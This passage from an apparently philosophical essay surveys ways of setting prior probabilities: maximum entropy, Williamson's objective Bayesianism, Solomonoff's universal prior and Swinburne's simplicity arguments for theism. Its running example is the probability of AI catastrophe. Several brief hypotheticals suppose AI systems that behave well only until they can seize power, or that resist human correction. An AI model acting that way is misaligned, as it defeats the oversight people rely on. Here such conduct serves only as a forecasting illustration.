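This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Jaynes described such a distribution as "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information". The same calculation with energy levels instead of faces gives the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which is one reason many physicists take the rule seriously.

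### Jon Williamson's three norms

Jon Williamson builds a theory of rational belief around this rule. His *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) sets out three norms.

- **Probability.** A person's credences should obey the laws of probability.
- **Calibration.** They should fit the person's evidence, and in particular what she knows about chances and frequencies.
- **Equivocation.** Otherwise they should be as non-committal as possible. The University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* page explains that credences should be near 0 or 1 only where the other two norms force them to be.

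Calibration usually leaves a set of distributions, and equivocation then selects the one with the highest entropy, or one close to it.

Jon Williamson argues for equivocating partly on the practical ground that extreme credences tend to lead to riskier actions. A doctor who is almost certain of a diagnosis may start a dangerous treatment, while a doctor who is unsure will order more tests. The argument applies to some decisions about AI, since a company that is almost certain its model is safe will release it. But suppose a government would shut down every large data center if it thought the probability of catastrophe was above 10%. Then a credence of 1/6 would lead to the shutdown, and a more extreme credence of 1/100 would not.

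Landes and Jon Williamson gave a more general argument in 2013, based on the worst expected loss that a forecaster's credences expose her to. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of AI catastrophe is between 1/10,000 and 1/6, a range someone might get by comparing AI with different sets of past cases. Let the forecaster's loss be −log₂ of the credence she gave to whatever happens, so that she loses more the lower that credence was.

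- With a credence of 1/100 in catastrophe, her expected loss is 1.12 bits if the chance is really 1/6.
- With a credence of 1/2, it is 1 bit whatever the chance is.
- With a credence of 1/6, it is at most 0.65 bits, and no other credence has a lower maximum.

The argument resembles Pettigrew's argument for caution, but here the worst case is limited to chances the evidence allows. It still depends on caring only about the worst case. If the chance is 1/10,000, the forecaster with a credence of 1/100 has a much smaller expected loss than the one with a credence of 1/6.

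### A policy for belief

Under Jon Williamson's rule, what a person should believe depends on her constraints and the language in which she describes the possibilities. Unlike a value of Timothy Williamson's P, a credence of 1/6 that she reaches this way does not measure how intrinsically plausible catastrophe is. According to a review for the Mathematical Association of America, Jon Williamson's theory leaves some probabilities open, and even the ones it settles depend on "more than evidence alone".

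The two theories differ most clearly in how they handle learning. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving every sequence of good and bad behavior by AI models equal probability, which is the maximum entropy distribution if she knows nothing else. She then learns that 98 models have all behaved well after deployment. If she conditions on those successes, her credence that the next model will behave well stays at 1/2, as with Carnap's state descriptions. On Jon Williamson's theory, she should not condition on them. She should treat the record as evidence about the chance of good behavior, and a standard statistical method gives 95% confidence that this chance is at least 97%. If she accepts that bound, calibration requires a credence of at least 97%, and equivocation then makes it exactly 97%.

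This avoids building a preference for lasting patterns into the prior, but that preference is still needed somewhere. Every emerald observed has been both green and grue, and no one can calibrate their beliefs about 2030 to both frequencies. Similarly, all 98 models have "behaved well" and have also "behaved well unless in a position to seize power". Deciding which record to project requires something like a judgment of plausibility, which maximizing entropy doesn't supply.

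### One-sixth or one-twentieth

If the only constraint is that the credence in catastrophe lies between 1/10,000 and 1/6, the credence that maximizes entropy depends on how finely the forecaster divides the future. She could use two cells, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Or she could use twenty, with one for catastrophe and nineteen for different futures without it, such as various ways of governing AI. The table gives the entropy for several credences in catastrophe, with the nineteen other cells sharing the remaining probability equally.

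| Credence in catastrophe | Entropy with two cells | Entropy with twenty cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.001 bits | 4.249 bits |
| 1/100 | 0.081 bits | 4.286 bits |
| 1/20 | 0.286 bits | **4.322 bits** |
| 1/6 | **0.650 bits** | 4.190 bits |

With two cells, the most even distribution would give catastrophe a probability of 1/2, which the evidence rules out. Entropy increases as the probability rises from 1/10,000 towards 1/2, so the rule gives her the highest credence in the range, 1/6. With twenty cells, the most even distribution gives catastrophe a probability of 1/20, which is already inside the range, so the constraint has no effect.

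In the first result, a range has the same effect as an exact figure. *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman, 1973) makes this point about averages. Someone who learns that a die's mean is between 4.5 and 5.5 must adopt the same distribution as someone who learns that it is exactly 4.5. Similarly, a forecaster with two cells gets 1/6 whether she knows that the chance is exactly 1/6 or only that it is between 1/10,000 and 1/6.

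The second result comes entirely from the number of cells. If catastrophe is one cell out of n, the prior is 1/6 for any n up to 6, then 1/n until n reaches 10,000, and 1/10,000 after that. If three of the twenty cells were kinds of catastrophe, the prior would be 3/20. The forecaster can therefore get any fraction within the range by choosing the cells, and she learns from the rule only that her prior should be in the range she started with.

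### Whether the language should matter

Teddy Seidenfeld proved in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) that this dependence on the choice of possibilities is general and can arise even when the same empirical constraints hold under each description. He concluded that the old problems with indifference also affect maximum entropy.

Defenders have two replies. One is that the descriptions reflect different knowledge. Shackel and Rowbottom mention a puzzle about a book of unknown color. The probability that it is colorful is 1/2 if we divide books into colorful and not colorful, but 7/9 if we list seven colors plus black and white. Paris and Vencovská claim that a correct use of maximum entropy resolves this puzzle. Someone who knows that there are seven colors knows more than someone who doesn't. But our forecaster already knew that the future could go well or badly in many ways, so she learned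 nothing by listing nineteen of the good ones.

The other reply, which is Jon Williamson's, is to accept that rational credences are relative to a language. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because people tend to have words for distinctions that have proved useful. Medical vocabulary, for example, reflects what doctors have learned over centuries about which differences between patients matter. But nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophe, so the categories that forecasters use for it are mostly a few years old and differ from one author to the next. If two forecasters get 1/6 and 1/20 because they use different categories, each can be rational in her own language without being able to give the other a reason to change her estimate.

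### Continuous quantities and a further paradox of chords

The forecaster might try to avoid cells by spreading her credence over the possible chances. For a continuous quantity x with density p(x), the natural version of entropy is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. But this is highest for an even spread over whatever scale she uses for x. For chances between 1/10,000 and 1/6, the same evidence therefore gives two more priors, one with a mean of 8.3% from an even spread over the chance itself and one with a mean of 2.2% from an even spread over its order of magnitude.

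Jaynes corrected the formula by adding a background measure m(x), which specifies how much weight each part of the scale should have to begin with:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

The result no longer changes when we change scales, as long as we convert m too. But someone must choose m, and if the range is the only constraint, the distribution with the highest entropy is proportional to m. Jaynes recognized that m therefore serves as a prior for complete ignorance, and he tried to derive it from symmetries like those of the thrown straws. There is no obvious symmetry of that kind for AI catastrophe.

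Objective Bayesians also disagree about what "maximally equivocal" means, and *Invariant Equivocation* discusses a dispute between Jon Williamson and Masterton over it. The interpretation could substantially change the resulting probability. For example, using two cells gives 16.7%, while spreading credence evenly over the chances gives 8.3%.

Shackel and Rowbottom tested whether we could use entropy to choose the scale too, by taking the distribution with the highest entropy of all possible distributions. They found that this leads to a new contradiction when applied to Bertrand's question about whether a random chord is longer than the side of the triangle.

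1. The set of chords has no measure of its own. To get probabilities, we have to match chords with points in some other space, and we can do that in infinitely many ways.
2. Some of the resulting distributions have unbounded entropy, so no single distribution has the most. The rule gives an answer only if all of these distributions agree about long chords.
3. Given a distribution on which a long chord has a probability above 1/2, we can exchange the roles of the long chords and the rest. That produces another distribution with unbounded entropy on which the probability is below 1/2. So they can all agree only if the probability is exactly 1/2.
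4. The same reasoning applies to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and to chords between half the side and the full side. Each group must also have a probability of 1/2.
5. Those two groups together make up all the chords that are not long. Their total probability is therefore 1/2 by step 3, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 by step 4.

If the distributions disagree, Bertrand's paradox returns, and if they agree, this contradiction arises. We could exclude distributions with unbounded entropy, but by the rule's own standard those are the least biased. Shackel and Rowbottom add that excluding them wouldn't help, because at least two of Bertrand's methods give distributions that are uniform in their own terms and have equal claims to maximum entropy.

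In *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, Chechile claims that maximum entropy resolves the paradox once we are clear about which primary variable we are applying it to. Shackel and Rowbottom would say this changes the question, since Bertrand didn't specify a variable. It makes little difference to a forecaster who is right. Even if Chechile is, the forecaster has to identify the primary variable for AI catastrophe before she can use the rule, and she wanted to use the rule to make that choice.

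Shackel and Rowbottom also report that Jon Williamson isn't troubled by cases where the rule gives more than one answer. They suspect his lack of concern is "mere whistling past the graveyard", because philosophers thought the same problem refuted the principle of indifference. Williamson's position is consistent, since he doesn't claim that evidence always determines a single credence, but it gives up the unique prior Jaynes was looking for.

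### Conflicts with conditioning

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a conflict between maximum entropy and conditionalization. Their example concerned the energy of a physical system, but a spinner that stops on 1, 2 or 3 is simpler. With no other information, maximum entropy gives each number a probability of 1/3. Suppose we then learn the spinner's mean.

| Mean | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
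|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2.5 | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% |

The probability of a 2 stays at 1/3 if the mean is 2 and falls if the mean is anything else. But for someone who conditionalizes, a prior has to equal the average of the posteriors she might reach, weighted by how probable each is. So her prior can be 1/3 only if she is certain, before learning anything about the spinner, that its mean is exactly 2.

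In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni deny that this is an inconsistency. In their view, "the mean is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer any number" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman replies that the first is positive information about the spinner and the second reports a lack of information, so they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule. Gage and Hestenes point out that the prior does imply an expected value of 2. Friedman answers that this is only a tentative estimate, and that nobody should be certain in advance that it will prove right. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, Shimony (1973) rejects a further defense by Hobson.

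Friedman seems to be right. Someone can assign the spinner an expected value of 2 and still think it is probably biased, as long as they have no idea in which direction.

Seidenfeld showed that Jaynes's die has a similar problem, and he extended the objection to evidence about the odds between two possibilities, a version that applies directly to AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities, extinction, permanent disempowerment and no catastrophe, and gives each 1/3, so her credence in catastrophe is 2/3. She then learns that extinction is nine times as probable as disempowerment, and nothing else. Maximizing entropy under this constraint lowers her credence in catastrophe to 58%. It also falls to 58% if she learns instead that disempowerment is nine times as probable as extinction. Any odds other than 1 to 1 would lower it, although they concern only the relative probability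 of the two kinds of catastrophe. If she expects to learn such odds, she can predict that her credence in catastrophe will fall, and it is hard to see why she should wait to lower it.

Jon Williamson accepts that the two ways of updating conflict, and in a 2011 paper he argues that the conflict counts against conditionalization. On his view, a person should work out her credences afresh from all her current evidence, and nothing requires her earlier credences to be an average of her later ones. This removes the inconsistency, but his starting probability is then not a prior in the usual sense. A forecaster who takes 1/6 from Williamson's rule and multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor of 10 gets 67%, which his theory doesn't support.

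She would have to ask how the new evidence changes the range of possible chances. With two cells, the results can be odd. If she learns that the chance of catastrophe is at least 1/10, a thousand times her previous lower limit, her credence stays at 1/6. If she learns instead that it is at most 1/50, her credence falls to 1/50. So evidence that rules out lower chances doesn't change her credence until the lower limit rises above 1/6.

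## Weighting hypotheses by simplicity of description

With maximum entropy, the forecaster got a prior of 1/6 from two cells and 1/20 from twenty, because the rule weights all cells equally unless her evidence requires otherwise. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that, from the start, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. She doesn't have to list the possibilities, because this prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

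### Programs as hypotheses

A computer program is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a thing, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it in a chosen programming language. A row of a million ones has a low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will produce it.

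A hypothesis can be a program too, one that computes the probability of each possible next observation from the earlier ones. "This coin lands heads 70% of the time" is a hypothesis of this kind, and so in principle is a complete theory of physics. The *universal prior* gives a hypothesis h the weight

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

so each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 13 bits gets 1/8,192.

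Coin tosses show where the formula comes from. Suppose a tiny language has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. Someone who tosses a fair coin and writes 0 for tails and 1 for heads will spell out the first program with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the others with probability 1/8 each. These add up to 1. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights can never add up to more than 1, even if there are infinitely many programs. Solomonoff's own version counts every program that produces a given output, so the weight is only roughly 2 to the power of minus the shortest length. (Richard Swinburne also appeals to simplicity, but he doesn't measure it by the length of a program.)

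### What recommends it

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) makes the most enthusiastic case for this prior. One advantage is that every computable hypothesis starts with a positive weight, so evidence can raise it. Other priors often lack this property. If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the proportion of AI models that behave well, the hypothesis that *all* of them do has a prior of zero, and no number of well-behaved models can change that. If she instead gives half of her probability to that hypothesis and spreads the other half evenly, observing 98 well-behaved models raises its probability from 50% to 99%. The universal prior similarly gives some weight to every proportion that a program can compute.

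Hutter also shows that regrouping the possibilities, for example by dividing "not black" into "white" and "colored", changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor. This limits how much the prior depends on the choice of cells. But the factor is unspecified, so we can't use the result to choose between 1/6 and 1/20, which differ by a factor of only 3.3.

### Why nobody can compute it

To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, we would have to run every shorter program and check what it produces. Some of these run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. So if we have found a 40-bit program, we know that the output's complexity is at most 40 bits, but we may never know whether a shorter program exists.

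We can still approximate the prior by stopping the search after a fixed time, but every computable approximation fails to predict some computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains this with a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by computing the method's prediction at each step and writing down whichever digit has the lower predicted probability. A computer can produce this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Approximations therefore lose the main attraction of the universal prior, which was that it covered every computable pattern.

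### Changing the programming language

K depends on the programming language, and the *invariance theorem* limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_A(h) − K_B(h)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in language A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so the shortest description in A is longer than the shortest in B by at most the interpreter's length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

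Adding a constant number of bits to a hypothesis's description changes its odds by a constant factor. The table shows how the odds between two hypotheses change if they are equally long in one language but the first is longer in another.

| Extra length of the first hypothesis | Factor by which its odds fall | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 128 | 0.8% |
| 11 bits | 2,048 | 0.05% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

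The difference between a prior of 1/100 and one of 1/10,000, which earlier seemed a serious disagreement about AI, is about 6.7 bits, less than the 8 bits that a single letter takes up in an ordinary text file.

The theorem allows even larger changes than the table suggests, because one hypothesis can get longer by c bits while its rival gets shorter by c bits. The odds can then change by a factor of 4^c, which is about 4 million if c is 11. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same limit for the weight of a single hypothesis and warns that constants of this kind may be large. Hutter thinks c is of reasonable size for "natural" languages, and he gives 100 as an example. A hundred bits is very little compared with a long record of observations, but a 100-bit change in the relative length of two hypotheses changes their odds by a factor of about 10³⁰.

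The constant also exists only once we have fixed the two languages. If we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, the difference in its complexity can be any size (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). We can always design a language in which a favorite hypothesis is a single short command.

A result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates this freedom. If a forecaster scales any universal prior down to 1% of its weight and gives the other 99% to any one computable hypothesis, the mixture is also a universal prior. One forecaster can therefore put 99% on a hypothesis that leads to AI catastrophe while another puts 99% on a hypothesis that doesn't, and both are using universal priors. Requiring forecasters to use a universal prior excludes almost no starting probability for AI catastrophe apart from 0 and 1.

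### Long sequences and single events

Defenders of the prior usually reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. This is true in the sense that, as Neth explains, any two universal priors will almost surely converge on the same predictions given enough shared observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter 2011) also gives a limit on the total error. Suppose the true hypothesis determines every observation and has a complexity of K bits. The probability assigned to each correct observation may fall short of 1, but over the whole infinite sequence these shortfalls add up to at most K × ln 2. If K is 100, the total is at most about 69, so over a million observations the average shortfall is less than 0.007%.

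The same limit is useless for a single event, because a shortfall can never be more than 1 and the limit is 69. Suppose AI develops without disaster until 2080 and then causes a catastrophe. A predictor could do very well on every observation before 2080, give the catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, and still keep its total error far below 69, because the limit permits a few dozen bad mistakes, including this one.

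Convergence also requires observations to which the hypotheses assign different probabilities. Leike and Hutter describe a case where AIXI, a theoretical AI agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior, never receives such observations. They construct a prior that favors, by 10 to 1 for example, a world that seems normal while the agent follows some fixed routine but gives it no further reward once it departs from the routine. While the agent follows the routine, this world and an ordinary one produce the same observations, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. The agent will keep following the routine, however foolish it is, as long as it expects more than a tenth of the maximum reward from doing so.

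Neth adds that the reply about convergence conflicts with the reply about approximation. Two computable approximations can each miss a pattern that the other allows for. They may then never converge, and shared evidence can drive them towards complete disagreement. So the guarantee that uncomputable priors converge doesn't extend to the approximations people can use.

Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity explains the good long-run performance. The same set of priors can be written as weighted averages of hypotheses, with no mention of short programs. Giving every hypothesis in the average some positive weight guarantees good predictions in the long run, and he doesn't see what a preference for simplicity adds. That seems right about the long run. In the short run the weights matter a great deal, but the theorems give no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

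### Looking for a privileged language

The constant would not be a problem if one language were the right one, but Neth uses Goodman's green and grue to show why the right language is hard to find. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes several more. But a language could have "ten zeros and then ones" as a basic command, and in that language the second program would be shorter. Someone who measured simplicity in that language and had seen ten zeros would then have reason to expect a one.

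Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers accepting only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language, but concedes that this just moves the choice to the reference language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple language as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The choice of language would then matter little for that paper's results, which concern learning from data. Agreement would also let two forecasters compare their priors for AI catastrophe, but it would give neither of them a reason to think the shared number was correct, just as agreeing to measure cubes by volume would not make 1/8 the right answer about the factory.

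Another idea is to put a prior on the languages and average over them, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does. But if the average includes every general-purpose language, the possible results are the same set of universal priors as before, so we are free to choose the languages' weights instead of a single language.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a more modest practice. Researchers in this field prove only theorems that hold for every general-purpose language, and a theory built on the universal prior should count a result as one of its predictions only if it doesn't depend on the language. This position is consistent, but it means the theory doesn't supply a starting probability for AI catastrophe, because that probability depends on the language.

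### Whether "AI causes a catastrophe" is short or long

Applying the formula to a sentence's estimated length gives a probability that depends on which terms are basic in the language. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2100" takes 20 bits and its negation takes 21, because of the extra "not". Their weights are then about one in a million and half of that. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the weights have to be rescaled, which gives catastrophe a probability of 2/3. If the language had a basic term for "AI causes no catastrophe" instead, the same calculation would give 1/3.

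The mistake is to treat the sentence as a complete hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter distinguish complete hypotheses, which fix a probability for every observation, from partial ones, each of which covers all the complete hypotheses that share some property. "All ravens are black" is partial, and so is "AI causes a catastrophe". The prior for AI catastrophe is therefore a sum over complete theories of the world, like the earlier sum, but weighted by the universal prior.

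A forecaster might therefore try a language whose basic terms come from physics. A complete hypothesis in this language consists of laws and a starting state. Whether AI destroys humanity follows from these and takes no extra bits to describe, so catastrophe has no description length of its own. To find out which hypotheses lead to catastrophe, she would have to run the programs that encode them, which nobody can do.

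In practice people reason with larger concepts, and the result depends on which ones they treat as basic. In the forecaster's two theories, capable AI systems either resist correction (a 40% chance of catastrophe) or accept it (1%). If "pursues a goal" is a basic term, resistance needs little further description, because a system that lets people change its goal will usually fail to achieve the original one. Acceptance then needs an extra clause. If "follows instructions" is basic instead, acceptance needs little further description, and resistance requires an account of the system's goals and when they override its instructions. The description lengths below are invented.

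| Basic term | Length of "resist" theory | Length of "accept" theory | Odds of "resist" | Prior for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pursues a goal" | 10 bits | 14 bits | 16 to 1 | 38% |
| "Follows instructions" | 16 bits | 9 bits | 1 to 128 | 1.3% |

Neither theory changed in length by more than 6 bits, which is less than one letter of text. Together the changes total 11 bits, which shifts the odds by a factor of 2,048. With only these two theories, the prior must stay between 1% and 40%, and the choice of basic term alone can move it across almost that whole range. A 2026 forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, contrasts two frameworks in a similar way to argue that such probabilities depend on the framework.

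Both vocabularies are reasonable, so choosing between them is harder than choosing between green and grue. A forecaster could defend the first by pointing to AI systems that have pursued goals nobody gave them, or the second by pointing to how often AI systems do what people ask. But these are observations about AI, so a prior that rests on them already includes evidence. Sterkenburg argues more generally that arguments for a particular language look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

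## How natural theology assigns an intrinsic probability to theism

Natural theology is the study of whether God exists using evidence available to everyone, without appealing to revelation. Probabilistic arguments of this kind need a starting probability for theism, and Richard Swinburne has done the most to defend one. Like Solomonoff, he gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, but he doesn't measure simplicity by counting symbols. In *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, Swinburne (2005) points out that we could write any theory as "a = b" with suitable definitions.

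He defines theism as the hypothesis that there is a God, a person who is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Its main rival is naturalism, the view that physical laws and the overall state of the universe ultimately explain everything that happens.

### Scope and simplicity

Swinburne applies Bayes' theorem to a hypothesis h, here theism, and separates the evidence e from the background knowledge k. An astronomer who proposes that a distant star has a planet can include a lot in k, such as Newton's laws and what we know about other planets. Someone who wants to explain the motions of *all* planets has to move the observations of planets from k to e. If a hypothesis is meant to explain everything, only tautologies remain in k, and the prior P(h | k) is then the hypothesis's *intrinsic probability*. Like Timothy Williamson's intrinsic plausibility, it doesn't depend on any investigation,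 but Swinburne says which features of a hypothesis determine it.

One factor is *scope*, which is how much a hypothesis tells us. The more it claims, and the more precisely, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. For example, the claim that a physical constant lies between 2 and 3 is less probable than the claim that it lies between 4 and 10.

The other feature, which he considers more important, is *simplicity*. A hypothesis is simpler if it postulates fewer entities, kinds of entity, and properties, if those properties are easier to observe, and if its laws are fewer and mathematically simpler. For example, a force that weakens with the square of the distance is simpler than one that weakens with the distance raised to a power slightly above 2.

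Swinburne's main argument for using simplicity resembles the problem of green and grue. A rival to Newton's law of gravity could include an extra term that equals zero until the average distance between galaxies reaches tomorrow's value. Both laws fit every observation so far, but their predictions for tomorrow differ. Swinburne says that only simplicity favors Newton's law. He adds that we can't avoid judgments of simplicity by sticking to modest hypotheses, because an astronomer's background knowledge already includes Newton's law.

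### Why Swinburne calls theism simple

Theism and naturalism are both about everything, so Swinburne gives them equal scope and compares only their simplicity. Theism postulates one entity with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. Naturalism postulates either a huge number of particles that all behave the same way, or a few entities with a complicated capacity to produce such particles. He concludes that theism is simpler and therefore intrinsically more probable.

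This depends on his view that an infinite degree of a property is simpler than a large finite one. We can understand "infinitely fast" without understanding any large number, and he says scientists preferred to think light was infinitely fast until they found evidence against it. He also thinks a limit calls for an explanation. If a god could create a universe of a certain mass but nothing heavier, we would want to know why the limit was there.

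Bradley (2002), in *The fine-tuning argument*, disputes both the history and the principle. In a dialogue by Galileo, the character who believes that light is instantaneous appeals to experience, since we see the flash of distant artillery at once but hear the sound later. He doesn't mention simplicity. Bradley says unlimited power is as puzzling as limited power, because we can ask why a being with unlimited power exists at all. He also doesn't accept that one god is simpler than several. If the signs of a burglary fit one, two or three burglars equally well, he sees no presumption in favor of one.

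Bradley's point about unlimited power seems fair, but it doesn't make the two hypotheses equal. An unlimited god is more probable than one with a particular limit, because that limit has to be specified with a number, but it is hard to say how much more probable.

### What rests on the prior

Suppose that all the evidence together is 100 times more probable if theism is true than if it is false.

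| Prior probability of theism | Odds after a Bayes factor of 100 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 1/10 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 1/100 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 100 to 999,999 | 0.01% |

Theism could be simpler than all its rivals whichever of these rows is correct, because its prior also depends on how many rivals there are. If there are more than a million, even the most probable hypothesis could have a prior of one in a million.

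Jeremy Gwiazda raised two objections about how Swinburne's probabilities add up. Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, answers both.

Gwiazda's objection about complexity starts from Swinburne's estimate of about 1/2 for the probability that God would create a world like ours. Since no posterior can be above 1, the intrinsic probability of theism can be at most twice that of the evidence, our world's most general features. But those features are far more complex than God is supposed to be, so if simplicity determines intrinsic probability, theism should be *much* more than twice as probable. Swinburne replies that this rule applies only to explanatory hypotheses, and that other propositions get their intrinsic probability from the hypotheses that would explain them. For example, if theism has a prior of 1% and the probability that God would create a world like ours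 is 1/2, such a world has a probability of at least 0.5%, however complex it is.

Gwiazda also argued that the priors of all the hypotheses that could explain the world must add up to 1, so they could not all be small. Swinburne answers that one of these hypotheses has to be true only if the world exists. Before considering any evidence, he says, we also have to allow for different worlds and for there being nothing at all, and he thinks it very probable at that stage that nothing exists. He gives possible values for these probabilities to show that his position is consistent.

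| Possibility | Prior | Probability of a world like ours |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 1% | 1/2 |
| First rival explanation | 0.05% | 1 |
| Second rival explanation | 0.001% | 1 |
| A different kind of world, without God | 0.5% | 0 |
| Nothing exists | about 98.4% | 0 |

The posterior probability of theism is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 + 0.001), or about 91%. This answers Gwiazda, since the numbers are consistent with the laws of probability. But if the first rival had a prior of 5% instead of 0.05%, the numbers would still be consistent and the posterior would be 9%. The argument needs theism to be many times more probable than its rivals, and we can't work out how many times from a list of the features that make a hypothesis simple.

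The table also shows how much a prior can depend on what is already assumed. If we assume only that something exists, theism's probability rises from 1% to about 64%, because this rules out the most probable alternative, that nothing exists.

### Whether we can count properties

If having fewer properties makes a hypothesis more probable, we need a way to count properties. Langtry (2011) argues in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* that Swinburne doesn't have one.

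Swinburne needs to be able to say how simple "if there are black holes, they all emit radiation" is, even though it doesn't claim that there are any black holes. So a hypothesis can postulate a property without entailing that anything has it. But a hypothesis doesn't postulate everything its consequences postulate. "Snow is white" entails "either snow is white or there are protons", so it would otherwise postulate the property of being a proton, which is absurd.

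Swinburne told Langtry that he rejects the principle about consequences. Without it, "this tablet contains aspirin" may not postulate the property of containing an acid, even though aspirin is an acid. The number of properties the hypothesis postulates would then depend on whether someone wrote "aspirin" or spelled out what aspirin is, and it is hard to see why that should affect the hypothesis's probability.

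Theism has a similar problem. Omnipotence, omniscience and perfect goodness look like three properties, but in earlier work Swinburne combined them into one, "pure, limitless intentional power", and inferred that theism is very simple. Langtry asks why we shouldn't reason the other way. If the two descriptions are equivalent, perhaps limitless intentional power is less simple than it sounds.

In a survey of the debate, *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Miller (2018) reports the reply that a theory's simplicity depends only on what it treats as fundamental, since Newton's laws are simple despite having endless complicated consequences. This explains why predicting a complex universe doesn't make theism complex. But the reply doesn't settle whether God's fundamental property is limitless power or whether power, knowledge and goodness are each fundamental.

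### Whether simplicity is a guide to truth

Even if we could measure simplicity, a simpler hypothesis might not be more likely to be true. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, discusses Swinburne's preference for properties that are easy to observe. This preference counts against grue, since we have to check the date as well as the color to tell whether something is grue. But Poston says that easily observed properties make a hypothesis easier to test, which is different from making it probable. The preference also counts against theism, because God has no shape, color or location.

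Swinburne would answer that without simplicity we couldn't make any predictions at all. The altered law of gravity does show that we need some preference that comes before the evidence, but nearly everyone would reject that law, whatever they thought about God. The same preference need not rank one unlimited mind above a large number of identical particles, since someone could reject every grue-like hypothesis and still think the particles are simpler.

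### Draper's modesty and coherence

Paul Draper replaces Swinburne's list with two features. A hypothesis is *modest* if it makes few specific claims, and *coherent* if its parts fit together in a uniform way. Modesty is close to the opposite of scope, and the laws of probability partly explain why it raises a hypothesis's prior, since "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Miller applies this to religions. If theism has a prior of 1/3, and the probability that God would become human given theism is 1/2, the prior of both is 1/6.

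Draper argues that theism has a low prior because it is immodest. He compares two general hypotheses about where minds and matter came from. On *source physicalism*, the physical world existed first and caused the mental world, and on *source idealism*, the mental world existed first and caused the physical world. The two hypotheses are equally specific, so Draper thinks they are equally probable, and each can have a prior of at most 1/2. Theism is a very specific form of source idealism, on which there is one creator, who is a person, all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Its prior must therefore be well below 1/2.

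Poston replies that the other forms of source idealism are much less plausible than theism. If two limited minds created the world, for instance, we would have no explanation for why there were two or why they had those limits. So he thinks theism should get most of source idealism's probability.

Suppose source idealism has a prior of 40%. Theism's prior is then 4% if it gets a tenth of that, and 32% if it gets four-fifths. Draper is right that each added claim tends to lower the probability, but he needs to say by how much. If one claim makes the next very likely, adding the second lowers the probability only a little. Draper himself accepts that unlimited power, knowledge and goodness fit together well, which supports theism's coherence.

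Draper also derives an upper bound on theism's probability without measuring anything. *Aesthetic deism* is like theism, except that God cares about beauty instead of moral goodness. The two seem equally simple, so Draper gives them the same prior. He thinks aesthetic deism explains evil slightly better, so theism is less probable than aesthetic deism once evil is considered. If they can't both be true, theism's probability must then be below 1/2. Miller notes that the argument needs this last assumption and that it is questionable.

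### Poston's three grand theories

Poston tries to get a prior without relying on simplicity in general. He assumes only that a fundamental limit with no deeper explanation counts heavily against a theory. For example, physicists look for a reason why gravity has the particular strength it does. In a theory of everything, nothing deeper could explain such a limit, so the theory's basic features should have no finite limits.

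He thinks three grand theories pass this test:

- **Theism**, on which one being with limitless intentional power governs what happens.
- **Atheism**, which he takes to be the view that everything basic is physical. To avoid unexplained values for the physical constants, its most plausible form holds that there are many universes and that every possibility occurs in one of them.
- **Axiarchism**, the view of John Leslie and others that the universe exists because it is good that it should. No person brings this about.

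Poston gives each explanation a prior of 1/3, given that something exists. This again uses the principle of indifference, but he argues that the principle is safe when we know how the explanations divide. They divide by whether the basic explanatory power belongs to an agent and, if not, whether it is normative, meaning that it depends on what is good.

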